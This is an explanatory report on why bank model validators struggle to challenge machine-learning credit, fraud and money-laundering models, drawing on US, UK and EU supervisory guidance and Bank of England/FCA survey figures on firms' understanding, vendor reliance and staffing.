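# Gaps in bank validators' competence with machine learning models

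## What validators do, and why machine learning makes it harder

Model validation is the independent testing of the statistical models a bank relies on. A large bank uses models to decide who gets a loan, stop payments on stolen cards, identify customers who may be laundering money and calculate how much capital it needs. Because one faulty model can cause many bad decisions before anyone notices, banks have each model tested by validators, staff or contractors who did not build it. Validators test the model's design, data, performance and limits, normally before it is first used and again at intervals. Their work is part of model risk management, which is the rules, staff and records a bank uses to control harm from wrong or misused models.

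Many of these models are now built with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives most of the model's form from past data. In older models, a developer specified the form, and a reviewer could go through the specification line by line. A machine learning model may contain thousands of numbers but have no specification beyond a page of settings.

### The job

Banks divide risk control into three lines. The business units are the first line, and model builders usually work in or near them. The second line is the risk functions that check the business units, and validators usually belong to it. Internal audit is the third line and assesses whether those checks work.

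*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bank staff know as SR 11-7, describes the validator's tasks in detail. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. US agencies replaced it in April 2026, but the replacement keeps the same three parts of validation and describes them more briefly, so the older text remains the better guide to the daily work.

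One part of validation is the review of conceptual soundness, in which the validator judges whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. The validator reads the developer's documents, asks why each variable is included, compares the method with published research and with alternatives, and checks that the data resemble the customers the bank will score. The review also includes sensitivity analysis. The validator changes an input slightly to see how far the output moves, changes several inputs together to find unexpected interactions, and tries extreme values to find where the model breaks down.

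Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. In back-testing, its best-known form, the validator compares forecasts with results over a period the developer did not use. A credit model can fail this test by ranking borrowers in the wrong order of risk, or by ranking them correctly but predicting 2% defaults where 4% occur. When forecasts miss, the validator has to work out whether the developer left out something material, got the form of the model wrong (for example, by assuming a straight-line relationship or ignoring an interaction between variables), or had bad luck.

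Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. The bank checks that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and it benchmarks the outputs against another model or an outside source. It also tracks how often staff override the model, because frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, suggest that the model needs rebuilding.

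All this is meant to produce "effective challenge", the central idea of the 2011 guidance, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC made it depend on incentives, competence and influence. A bank's management can largely create the incentives and influence through separate reporting lines, sensible pay and the authority to block a model, but it has to find people who are competent. Competence matters more than it may seem to, because the agencies also warned validators against treating the developer, who knows the model best, as an objective or sole source of information.

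### Credit, fraud and money laundering

Three uses of models matter most here, and they differ in what happens after the model produces a number.

A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The lender compares the estimate with a cut-off and approves the application, declines it or passes it to an underwriter. It may also use the estimate to set the interest rate or the credit limit. The lender often waits a year or two to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out whether a declined applicant would have.

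A bank's fraud model scores a payment in a fraction of a second, and the bank then lets it through, blocks it, or asks the customer to confirm it. Customers complain about payments they did not make, so within days or weeks the bank learns about most of the fraud the model missed. It learns less about false alarms, because it can't observe whether a blocked payment would have led to a loss.

A money-laundering model usually raises an alert without triggering an automatic decision about the customer. An investigator then reads the file and either closes the case or reports the customer to the authorities. The bank rarely finds out whether the customer was in fact laundering money. It has only the investigator's opinion, and only on the cases that the system flagged.

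Outcomes analysis, which seems to require the least understanding of the model, is slow for credit, quick but one-sided for fraud, and nearly unavailable for money laundering. Where it is weak, validators must rely more on assessing conceptual soundness, the part of the review that machine learning complicates most.

### A scorecard and a boosted model

Take a conventional credit scorecard with twelve features (a feature is one input variable, such as income or the number of missed payments). Underneath it is a logistic regression, which gives the probability of default $p$ through the equation

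$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_{12} x_{12}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of default. Each $x$ is a feature and each $\beta$ is a coefficient estimated from past loans. If the coefficient on missed payments is 0.4, then one more missed payment multiplies the odds of default by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, for every applicant, whatever their income or age.

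A validator can therefore go down the list. Missed payments should have a positive sign and income a negative one. Suppose income comes out positive. Perhaps two features overlap so heavily that the regression has split their effect in an odd way, perhaps someone coded the data backwards, or perhaps the sample holds only applicants whom an earlier underwriter liked for other reasons. Each of these is a question that the validator can take to the developer. Each coefficient also has a standard error, which indicates whether the estimate differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Twelve signs, twelve sizes, twelve standard errors: a competent reviewer can do this part in an afternoon. (It is no guarantee. A coefficient describes a feature's effect with the others held fixed, and a scorecard can have twelve sensible signs and still be a poor model.)

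Now replace the scorecard with gradient boosting, a machine learning method that adds up many small decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes/no tests, such as "income below £30,000?" and then "more than two missed payments?", that ends in a number. The algorithm starts from one constant for everybody. It computes, for each past borrower, the difference between what happened (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the current predicted probability. It fits a small tree to those differences, adds a fraction of that tree to the total, recomputes the differences and fits the next tree. After 500 rounds the model is

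$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = F_0 + \eta\,\big[f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_{500}(x)\big]$$

where $F_0$ is the starting constant, each $f$ is a tree and $\eta$ is the fraction, perhaps 0.05. If every tree is four tests deep, it can hold 15 tests and 16 end values, which makes up to 7,500 tests and 8,000 end values in all.

The boosted model has no coefficient on income. Income may appear in a thousand of the tests, at different thresholds, each time under conditions that involve other features. Reading the trees one at a time does not help much, because tree 300 corrects the sum of the 299 before it and means little without them. There is no longer a single answer to whether higher income lowers the risk. It may for most applicants, but among those who have held their job for less than a month, the predicted risk might rise with stated income. That could reflect a real pattern among people who overstate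 their income, or it could come from forty borrowers who happened to default. A scorecard developer would have had to add such an interaction deliberately and defend it. Training adds many such interactions to the boosted model automatically, and the validator has to find them before anyone can debate them.

With a tree-based model, validators can no longer check the sign of each coefficient. They also can't use the usual formulas for standard errors, which require regression coefficients. Nor can they ask for a reason behind each modelling choice, because the developer made perhaps a dozen, such as the number and depth of the trees, and training determined the rest. Common gradient boosting software does accept a constraint that prevents predicted risk from falling as missed payments rise, and a validator can confirm that the constraint is on. This restores the sign check for the features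 it covers, but the sizes of their effects and their interactions remain as obscure as before.

Sensitivity analysis is still useful on the boosted model, but it is less informative. On the scorecard, one test per feature is enough, because the feature's effect on the log-odds is the same everywhere. On the boosted model, each test describes only how the model treats applicants similar to the one tested. Twelve features with ten possible values each make a trillion combinations, so any set of tests covers a tiny fraction of them. The results are also harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve and OCC told reviewers that a large jump in output after a small change in input can indicate an unstable model. A tree-based model's output changes only in jumps, at its thresholds, so the validator has to judge which jumps are too big. Testing extreme values is less informative too, because the output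 is flat beyond the last income threshold, and an applicant who earns £1 million gets the same score as one who earns £10 million. A reviewer could mistake this flatness, which only reflects how trees work, for robustness.

Other checks work almost as well as before. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results, so it works the same way for any model. Checks on data and code also still work, though they take longer when there are hundreds of features. Benchmarking may even become more useful. The validator can fit the old twelve-feature scorecard to the same data, use it as a challenger model (a second model built for comparison), and pull the files of applicants whom the two models treat most differently. However, banks use boosted models because they find patterns that a scorecard cannot express, so some disagreement is expected. The comparison helps the validator decide which files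 to examine, but it doesn't settle which model is right.

A boosted model can predict better on data its developer never touched and still fail later, because those data generally come from the same conditions as the rest. Suppose a marketing campaign brought in unusually reliable customers one year, most of whom had just changed their phone number. A boosted model with "age of phone number" among its features would score new numbers as safe, and the held-back loans from that year would confirm it. The next year, with the campaign over, the scores would be wrong, and the credit losses that reveal this may be eighteen months away. With a scorecard, a validator would see a coefficient with a strange sign and ask about it on the first day, but a boosted model has no such coefficient, so the validator would have to suspect the feature before knowing to check it.

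Explanation tools, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, estimate how much each feature contributed to a machine learning model's prediction. A bank can also choose an inherently interpretable model, whose workings a reviewer can read directly. Either approach may make a model easier to understand, but the reviewer still needs to know what the tool or type of model can and cannot reveal. The rules address this need for expertise.

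### What the rules ask reviewers to know

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that validators should have "the requisite knowledge, skills, and expertise". Complex models may require a high level of technical expertise, they wrote, and validators should also know the line of business and the model's intended use. If validation found significant deficiencies, the agencies said the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

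On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as SR 26-2, replaced that text after fifteen years. Its definition of effective challenge still includes expertise, and assigns the task to "individuals with the appropriate expertise", sufficient independence and the standing to effect change. It drops the sentence about knowing the line of business and the expectation of a review at least once a year. The timing of reviews now varies with the model and its purpose.

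The most consequential change for machine learning is a sentence on conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that a review of theoretical construction matters for some models, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This is realistic, because a boosted model has no theory in the sense that a bond-pricing model does, and a validator who had to assess its theory would have to invent one. But the agencies did not define an interpretability measure or indicate how good one has to be. Validators of these models therefore need no less expertise than before, because they must now judge whether the output of an explanation tool can be believed.

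The Federal Reserve and its partners also excluded generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or other content, and systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving", but reminded banks that their own risk management should still determine the controls on these systems. The guidance covers gradient boosting and other non-generative machine learning. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the new guidance to national banks, announced a plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on money-laundering models.

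The 2026 guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. It therefore seems that an examiner who meets a validator unable to explain a boosted model could not base a criticism on the guidance, and would have to tie the weakness to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

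The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. It says validators need "the requisite technical expertise and sufficient familiarity with the line of business", and that internal audit should independently verify that they have it. The new US guidance does not spell out such a check. SS1/23 also goes further in defining terms, distinguishing two that people in the field often use interchangeably. Interpretability is "the ease or difficulty of predicting what a model will do", while explainability is the degree to which a person can understand its workings in non-technical terms. A boosted model could be fairly interpretable but hard to explain. A validator who has run thousands of test cases may predict its scores quite well and still be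 unable to tell a board member why the model produces them.

Under SS1/23, a bank may count both properties when it rates a model's complexity, and that rating determines how closely validators examine the model. An opaque model gets more scrutiny, but the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has not banned such models or set a minimum level of explainability. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) reports that eleven respondents to its consultation addressed the question on AI and machine learning. They broadly thought the principles sufficient, but they pointed out that explaining how such a model produces its outputs can be hard, and one suggested that practical examples would help. The PRA said it would consider these replies alongside other evidence before deciding on further policy.

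In the euro area, the relevant text is the European Central Bank's guide to internal models, the models banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. The guide does not cover fraud and money-laundering models, but in June 2024 large euro-area banks computed about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures with internal models. The July 2025 revision added the guide's first section on machine learning. The ECB (2025) said the aim was for such models to be "adequately explainable" and for their performance to justify their complexity. Under the second condition, a validator can object to the complexity itself if a boosted model only slightly outperforms the scorecard. The American and British texts support this objection less directly.

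*Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), by the consultancy Management Solutions, summarises the section. According to this summary, all three lines and senior managers need sufficient knowledge of machine learning. Validators should question whether the complexity is justified, how the developer chose the settings, and whether the results remain stable when the random element in training changes. They should also assess the explanation tools at least once a year. Management Solutions reports that the June 2026 version of the guide keeps these expectations. They are the most specific in the rules described here and the closest to a list of what a validator of machine learning would need to be able to do.

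The texts describe the expertise validators need as "requisite", "appropriate" or "sufficient", all of which depend on the model. None of the texts sets an examination or a syllabus. The required level of knowledge therefore rises whenever a developer adopts a harder method, even if no one on the validation team has learned it.

### The competence gap

The competence gap is the difference between what a validator must understand to challenge a model and what the validator does understand. It has three possible sources, which need different remedies.

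Lack of skill means that the knowledge exists but the bank's reviewers do not have it, so training or hiring would fix the problem. Suppose a developer tries 200 combinations of settings, keeps the one that scores best on the held-back sample, and then reports the accuracy on that same sample as though it had played no part in the choice. The reported accuracy is too high. Anyone with training in machine learning would check for this early on, but a validator who has spent fifteen years on scorecards might never think to ask how many combinations the developer tried.

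Lack of method is a different kind of problem, because no available technique would give even an expert the understanding sought. A boosted model with 100 features has 161,700 possible sets of three, and trees four tests deep can combine the features in any of them. An expert can rank the interactions by strength and inspect the top twenty, but has no technique for reaching a reasoned judgement on all the others. The bank could avoid the difficulty by picking a simpler model, but training the validator would not solve it for the model the bank has.

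Reviewers lack access when they cannot see a model's code, data or design, usually because a vendor owns them. A bank that buys a fraud score may see little more than the transaction that goes in and the score that comes out. The Federal Reserve and its partners hold that the principles of model risk management apply even though a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology. The Prudential Regulation Authority likewise accepts that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information, but expects the bank to obtain enough documentation to validate its own use of the product. The bank can address the lack of access through its contract with the vendor or by buying from another one.

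A validator may fail for lack of skill, access or a method, and a thought experiment separates these causes. The best expert in the world gets the model and everything the bank's validator can see. If the expert succeeds where the validator failed, the bank lacks skill. If the expert fails too, the next step is to provide the vendor's code and training data. If the expert then succeeds, access was the obstacle, and if not, the method does not exist.

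Real cases mix gaps in staff skills, limits of the science and restrictions on vendors' code, and one problem can hide another. A validation team that could not have read the vendor's code anyway has little reason to press for access, and may sincerely blame the vendor. A team that has never used an explanation tool may report that machine learning models are inexplicable, when a better-trained team could have partly explained them. Managers also make the opposite mistake, sending validators for training on a question that nobody can yet answer. So when a banker tells a surveyor that a model "lacks explainability", the complaint could concern any of these problems.

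## What banks say in surveys about understanding and staff

The main British evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets. The two bodies published it on 26 October 2026, with answers from 196 firms, 86% of which used AI. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, and describe only those firms rather than the whole sector (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

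The respondents in this series include insurers, asset managers and payment companies as well as banks. The term "AI" covers both chatbots that draft emails and models that decline loans. Respondents answer for their whole firm, and no one asked validators separately what they understand.

### Systems that firms build and systems that they buy

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems. If all 105 firms answered, about 81 claimed deep knowledge of their own systems and 25 of third-party ones.

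The same firms reported on both the models they built and the models they bought, so differences between careful and careless firms can't explain the gap of 53 percentage points. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain most of it either, because staff who can analyse their own firm's model could analyse a vendor's if the vendor let them see it. That leaves lack of access as the most likely explanation, though not the only possible one. A bank that builds a model employs the developer, whose knowledge counts as the firm's, while the developer of a purchased model works for the vendor. Some of the gap may come from having no developer to ask, and that part would remain even if the vendor shared all its code.

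This second explanation also makes the 77% less reassuring. If developers hold most of a firm's knowledge of its home-built systems, the figure is little evidence of how well the validators who challenge them understand those systems.

Each bank answered for the whole firm, so the person who understands a model in depth may be its developer rather than a validator. If nobody at the bank has that understanding, the bank's own validators don't either, though an outside contractor might. The 77% and the 24% are therefore probably upper limits on the share of firms whose validators have deep knowledge, which could be a good deal lower.

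The options respondents were choosing between are somewhat unclear. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same two percentages but describes them as the shares of firms that "relied on" deep technical understanding. It also reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for third-party systems. If the 24% and the 81% have the same base, some firms must have given both answers, because the figures add up to more than 100%. That would be more consistent with a question about why a firm trusts a system than with one about how much it knows. A bank might then know a vendor's model fairly well but not list that knowledge among its reasons for trust. In that case 24% is slightly too low as an upper limit, though it would take many such banks to close the 53-point gap.

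Legal 500's 81% figure applies to highly material third-party systems, meaning those with the largest effect on the firm or its customers. Vendor assurance typically consists of test results, documents and warranties from the vendor, so the validator is given the account of a developer who also wants to sell the model. The US agencies warned in 2011 against relying on such an account alone. The figure shows that most of these firms rely on vendor assurance when they cannot inspect a system's inner workings, but they may also validate the system with tests of their own.

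When asked about governance, 54% of respondents named applying model risk management principles to vendor-supplied models as a problem, the most common answer, and 49% named the oversight of systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Fewer treated opacity as a reason not to buy. According to Wraight, 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, behind information security and operational resilience at 40%. Since 24% reported deep knowledge of the systems they bought, at least 42% neither reported such knowledge nor saw limited transparency as a major constraint (again assuming that the same firms answered both questions).

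The remaining 23% of respondents, about 24 firms, did not claim deep knowledge even of systems they had built. Access should not be the problem, since the code and data are their own. Either their staff lack the skill or no available technique can make the systems intelligible. However, a firm may call a system "internally developed" when its staff have written a few thousand lines of code around a vendor's language model, in which case the part nobody understands is still the vendor's.

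### How far the access problem reaches

Third-party systems made up 17% of reported AI in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among high-materiality systems, the share rose faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. The number of high-materiality systems also grew over those two years, but their share of the total fell from 16% to about 7% because firms added so many minor systems. Third-party systems of high materiality are therefore now roughly 4% of all reported systems (53% of 7%). The access problem is most serious in these few systems, and a validation team could in principle spend most of its time on them.

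Lewis Silkin reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones. But the percentages on understanding count each firm once, so a building society with three systems weighs as much as any of those ten. The survey could therefore show 24% whether all ten understood the systems they bought or none did, even though those ten presumably have most of the customers.

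Firms seem to be seeking more access through their contracts. Lewis Silkin's list of terms that are a growing focus includes audit and oversight rights, transparency about training data and the model's behaviour and limitations, and terms on changes and updates to the model. A validator would want all of these. The terms on changes matter more than they may appear to, because if a vendor retrains its fraud-scoring model in March, the bank is no longer using the model it validated in January.

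Firms may have limited bargaining power because their relationships are concentrated among a few providers. The three largest providers of model APIs (the connections through which a bank sends data to a vendor's model and receives an answer) accounted for 54% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing providers for 79%. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan. This suggests that switching providers is harder to do than to write into a policy. Cloud providers often supply computing but no model, so the figures don't mean that banks are stuck with a particular credit score. Among respondents, 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

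When validators can't understand a system in advance, the natural fallback is to monitor it closely in use. In the survey, 94% of respondents reported firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% reported a central governance or model-risk forum. But firms reported ongoing monitoring and periodic review much less often than human approval, pre-deployment review and vendor checks, so their controls were strongest before deployment, when they knew least about purchased systems.

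### The 2024 answers

The 2026 results are a poor guide to credit and fraud models in particular, because generative AI now accounts for 56% of the systems that firms reported. In the third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models (large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots) made up 17% of reported uses. Gradient boosting was by far the most common type of model, at 32%, followed by transformers, the design behind most language models, at 10%. Firms answering in 2024 were therefore much more likely to have boosted trees in mind.

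That survey had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks reporting on their British operations. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used and 34% a "complete understanding". The Bank and FCA attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of third-party models, so this figure too mainly reflects firms' access to the models.

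It is tempting to set 34% beside 77% and conclude that understanding has more than doubled. The following comparison gives several reasons not to.

| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
| Share using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Form of the answer on understanding | One rating for all of a firm's AI | Separate answers for in-house and third-party systems |
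| Result | 34% complete, 46% partial | Deep for 77% in-house, 24% third-party |
| Foundation or generative models | 17% of uses | 56% of systems |
| High-materiality share | 16% | About 7% |
| Third-party share | 33% | 39% |

Legal 500 warns that the pool of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two years. The change in wording alone could account for most of the apparent improvement. For example, a bank that knows its ten in-house models well, but not the two fraud scores it buys from a vendor, would have reported "partial understanding" in 2024. In 2026 the same bank would report deep knowledge of its in-house systems but not of the others, even if nothing there had changed. If anything, the two surveys agree, since respondents in both years said that they mainly lacked understanding of the models they had bought.

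The 2024 claims of "complete" understanding are hard to take literally. About a third of reported uses ran on gradient boosting, which even experts understand only in part. The roughly 34 firms that made this claim may have had simpler models, but more likely many of them meant something weaker, such as knowing what data go in, what the output is for and how accurate it has been. A validator who knows only these things can still miss a feature that will later fail.

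Self-assessment is also unreliable because people who know little about a subject often can't see what they are missing. A bank that hired three good machine learning specialists might change its answer from "complete" to "partial" within a year, as they pointed out what nobody had checked. So it would be wrong to rank firms by their answers, or to treat a future rise in "complete" answers as good news by itself.

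Still, the 46% who reported partial understanding are more credible than the 34% who reported complete understanding. The Bank and FCA published only anonymised totals, but banks knew their supervisors would read their answers. That gave them a strong reason to appear in control of their models, so firms that admitted partial understanding did so against their own interest.

### Explanation tools without understanding

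In 2024, 81% of firms that used AI applied some method of explaining their models' outputs. The most common methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%), and more than half of the firms used three or more methods. Feature importance ranks features by how much they matter to the model as a whole. SHAP divides an individual prediction among the features by considering all the combinations in which they could appear.

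These two do different jobs for a validator. Take again the boosted model in which higher income raises the predicted risk only for applicants new to their job. A ranking might put income third out of a hundred features, and the validator would learn that it matters and nothing about the reversal. Individual SHAP values could reveal it, provided that someone looked at applicants with short job tenure and noticed that the sign had flipped. (Whether SHAP values are accurate is a separate question, for those who have tested them.)

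The Bank of England's 2024 percentages for explanation methods and understanding had different bases, so they need to be converted to numbers of firms before they can be compared. About 88 of the 118 firms used AI, and 81% of those, or roughly 72, had an explanation method. About 100 firms used AI or planned to, and 34% of those, or roughly 34, claimed complete understanding. Even if all 34 had an explanation method, about 38 firms, at least half of those with a method, claimed less than complete understanding. Many banks and insurers therefore had the most common tools but did not believe they fully understood their AI, which counts against the idea that installing the software closes the gap.

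The survey doesn't show what would close the gap, because the same two percentages could reflect limited access to models, a lack of skill or the limits of the method. A firm might run SHAP on its own models but be unable to explain a vendor's. Its staff might produce SHAP charts without knowing how to read them. Or the charts might be as good as such charts get and still leave questions open. Developers also commonly include a SHAP chart in the documents they send for validation, so a firm could truthfully answer that it uses SHAP even if its validators had never computed a value.

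After deployment, 88% of AI users reported monitoring their models with metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, which compare predictions with known outcomes. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it catches. For robustness and stability metrics, which show how a model behaves when conditions change, the figure was 72%. Accuracy requires the least insight into how a model works, so its popularity makes sense when insight is scarce, though it helps little with money laundering.

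In the Bank of England's 2024 figures, third parties supplied 64% of the AI used in risk and compliance, compared with a third of AI overall. Only human resources, at 65%, depended on them more. Money-laundering controls normally belong to compliance, so the people validating AI for those controls probably face the worst combination the surveys describe, with few outcomes to test against and models designed by a third party.

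### The shortage of talent

Firms told the Bank of England and FCA in 2024 that "insufficient talent and access to skills" was the second-largest non-regulatory constraint on their use of AI, after the safety, security and robustness of the models. This is the most direct evidence of a lack of skill in these surveys, but the ranking doesn't show how many posts were vacant or what work the missing staff would have done.

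The survey answer also does not distinguish between developers and validators. A constraint on the use of AI is mainly a shortage of people who can build and run it. Banks recruit machine learning developers and validators from much the same pool, so a bank that finds one good candidate has to choose between the two teams. If it chooses development, it eases the constraint on using AI but widens the competence gap, because the same validation team must now review more models of greater complexity.

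Weak validators can affect such an answer in opposite ways. A validator who doesn't know enough to object to a boosted model will approve it, and the business will feel no constraint. One who knows enough to be worried, but not enough to settle the worry, will delay the model. Some slow approvals therefore reflect a shortage of expertise, and some quick ones might too. Participants at the Bank of England's (2026) AI roundtables gave "bottlenecks in AI skills and expertise" as one possible reason for the caution of second-line functions, though they disagreed over whether the caution was excessive.

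International evidence is similar but less precise. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) surveyed both institutions and financial authorities for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising what appears to be the same survey, quotes a description of missing AI talent and expertise as a "critical barrier to AI deployment in financial services", so this finding, too, is about deployment. The firm lists the lack of skilled people among the persistent obstacles, along with poor data and old computer systems, and says that lack of explainability remains among the top-ranked risks. It also reports that regulators, firms and vendors have clearly different views of the main risks, which is a reason for care with any global average that combines them.

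A November 2026 report on responsible AI governance by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, lists the need for stronger accountability and skills among six challenges, alongside third-party risks and the scaling of controls, according to a summary by Legal 500. PwC, the accountancy and consulting firm that supported the work, sells advice on all of these, as do many of the firms that publish on staffing. Their claims of a staff shortage therefore need more support than claims of adequate staffing would.

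### More staff, and for what

The people who run model risk management are better placed to say what their teams lack than someone answering a survey for the whole firm. On 9 October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman brought together senior heads of model risk management from ten banks and building societies. Two of its advisers joined them: Colin Jennings, a former chief risk officer who had also worked at the Prudential Regulation Authority, and Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They met under Chatham House rules, so the consultancy could publish what people said but not who said it. Ten firms are too few to represent the sector, and they chose to attend.

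The roundtable participants reported a "significant headcount increase", though the published notes give no figure. They linked the extra staff and cost to SS1/23, the British rules on model risk, rather than to machine learning. In particular, they cited the documentation and management of additional models and "DQMs". These are deterministic quantitative methods, such as fixed decision rules or large spreadsheet calculations, which involve no statistical estimate and which many banks had never put through model risk controls. A bank could double its model risk staff to catalogue spreadsheets without adding anyone who can review a boosted model. The roundtable is therefore evidence that these banks were spending more on model risk, but only weak evidence that the competence gap was closing.

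More models also raise the number of reviewers needed, whatever their skills. In 2024 the Bank of England found that the median respondent had nine AI uses and expected 21 within three years. The median was already 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. Validation teams wouldn't give every use the same attention, because firms rated 62% of the uses as low materiality and the rules permit lighter reviews for those. If they did, the team at the median firm would have to grow to about 2.3 times its size to keep up with the expected increase. Headcount can't show whether validators are keeping up with their work unless it is reported with the number of models and some measure of how hard they are to review.

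At the roundtable, the heads of model risk management said that many AI teams and vendors come from outside banking and do not know banks' processes, compliance requirements or the controls that apply over a model's life. This differs from the usual concern that validators know banking but not machine learning. The heads wanted stronger standards for third parties and better induction.

Recruits tend to arrive with either the technical expertise or the knowledge of the business that SS1/23 asks for, but not both. A data scientist from a technology company might immediately check how many settings the developer tried, but not realise that a sample of approved loans excludes applicants the bank turned away. A validator with long experience of scorecards would think of those applicants first, but would need technical training. That training takes time, and the data scientist would need a few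 years in a bank to learn the business. Pairing them on the same review would be faster, but the bank would have to pay two people to review each model.

A third possibility is a specialist unit that validates only machine learning. Participants mentioned this option alongside the first line and the general model risk team, but said their teams still needed clarity on who should do the testing. A specialist unit makes sense when the skill is scarce, because a few experts working together can cover a whole bank and learn from each other. It also moves the review further from the business line, and it doesn't help when a vendor won't disclose how its fraud score works.

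Participants also suggested ways to make better use of existing staff. After a period of scattered pilots, they recommended grouping similar uses of AI, which would let validators do the common part of the review once. They wanted monitoring to cover the performance of both the model and the people who work with it, with defined triggers for escalation and the ability to switch to automated testing when volume and risk justify it. Automated tests would save time on checks that someone already knows how to specify, but the harder part of reviewing a boosted model is working out which checks are needed.

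### Models that never reach a validator

The heads of model risk management also worried that banks could reduce the burden by not classifying some systems as models. The definition of a "model" is still in dispute, and Oliver Wyman records a debate about the incentive to classify or de-classify systems to manage the workload. A system outside the definition needs no validation. Leaving out some systems, such as a grammar checker, is harmless. Others fall partly within the remit of model risk management, and the participants were unsure who owned or monitored them. A bank short of skilled validators has a motive to decide that these are not models, and each one it excludes makes its staffing look more adequate than it is.

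A second survey suggests that systems outside normal controls are common. FT Longitude, a research business of the Financial Times, questioned 300 banking leaders in 31 countries for the software companies SAS and Microsoft. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 92% said their bank had developed or was operating at least one large language model outside its formal governance framework, and 26% said it had no dedicated policy on AI model risk. Only 18% had AI governance processes that were fully operational and embedded. In the Bank and FCA's 2026 survey, 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Both results can be true, because a general statement of principles is much easier to produce than a working process, and the surveys cover different firms in different countries.

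SAS and Microsoft both sell AI products, and SAS sells risk software to banks, so it suits them to find a large gap between ambition and governance. Their choice of indicators partly reflects this. The sponsors present it as a weakness that only 36% of banks continuously retrain or update their AI models, but a validator could see less frequent updates as a strength. A model that changes every night is never quite the one that passed review, and a bank without the staff to revalidate it might be wise to leave it unchanged for six months. It is fairer to worry that only 19% of banks monitor drift (the gradual change in data or customer behaviour that makes a model go wrong) in real time, though monthly checks can be safe for a slow-moving credit model.

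In the same survey, 63% of respondents were open to using a black-box model, whose decisions are largely or wholly opaque, if it beat an explainable one on performance, returns or liquidity. The question was hypothetical, and a willing executive may still have to get the model past the second line. But this is the survey's only result that bears on validators' standing rather than their knowledge, and effective challenge depends on influence as well as competence. At most of these banks, a validator who objected that they could not tell why a model gave its answers would be raising this with someone who has already said that a good enough return would outweigh the objection.

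## What supervisors found when they reviewed banks

Supervisors can find weaknesses that a bank may not know about or may not admit in a survey, because they can ask for its documents, compare them and question the people who wrote them. Banks have a harder time embellishing this kind of evidence, but much less of it is published. Supervisors in Britain and Singapore have published their observations of machine learning in financial firms without naming any that fell short. They chose the firms for their own purposes, so their findings can't be used to estimate what percentage of the industry has a given weakness.

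### Complex models recorded as simple

In 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reviewed how firms govern AI and machine learning models under SS1/23. It presented its thinking to chief risk officers on 20 and 22 October, and 21 firms attended (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). They included some of the largest firms the PRA regulates, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from one of the Bank's deputy governors to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

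The slides from those sessions, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), contain only two points that the PRA labelled as observations of firms, one about how they rate their models and one about how often they monitor them. Most of the rest is the PRA's view of what can go wrong with machine learning, which is useful to a validator but doesn't show how many validators make mistakes with it. The PRA also didn't say how many firms it had reviewed, and the figure of 21 is the number of firms that attended the sessions.

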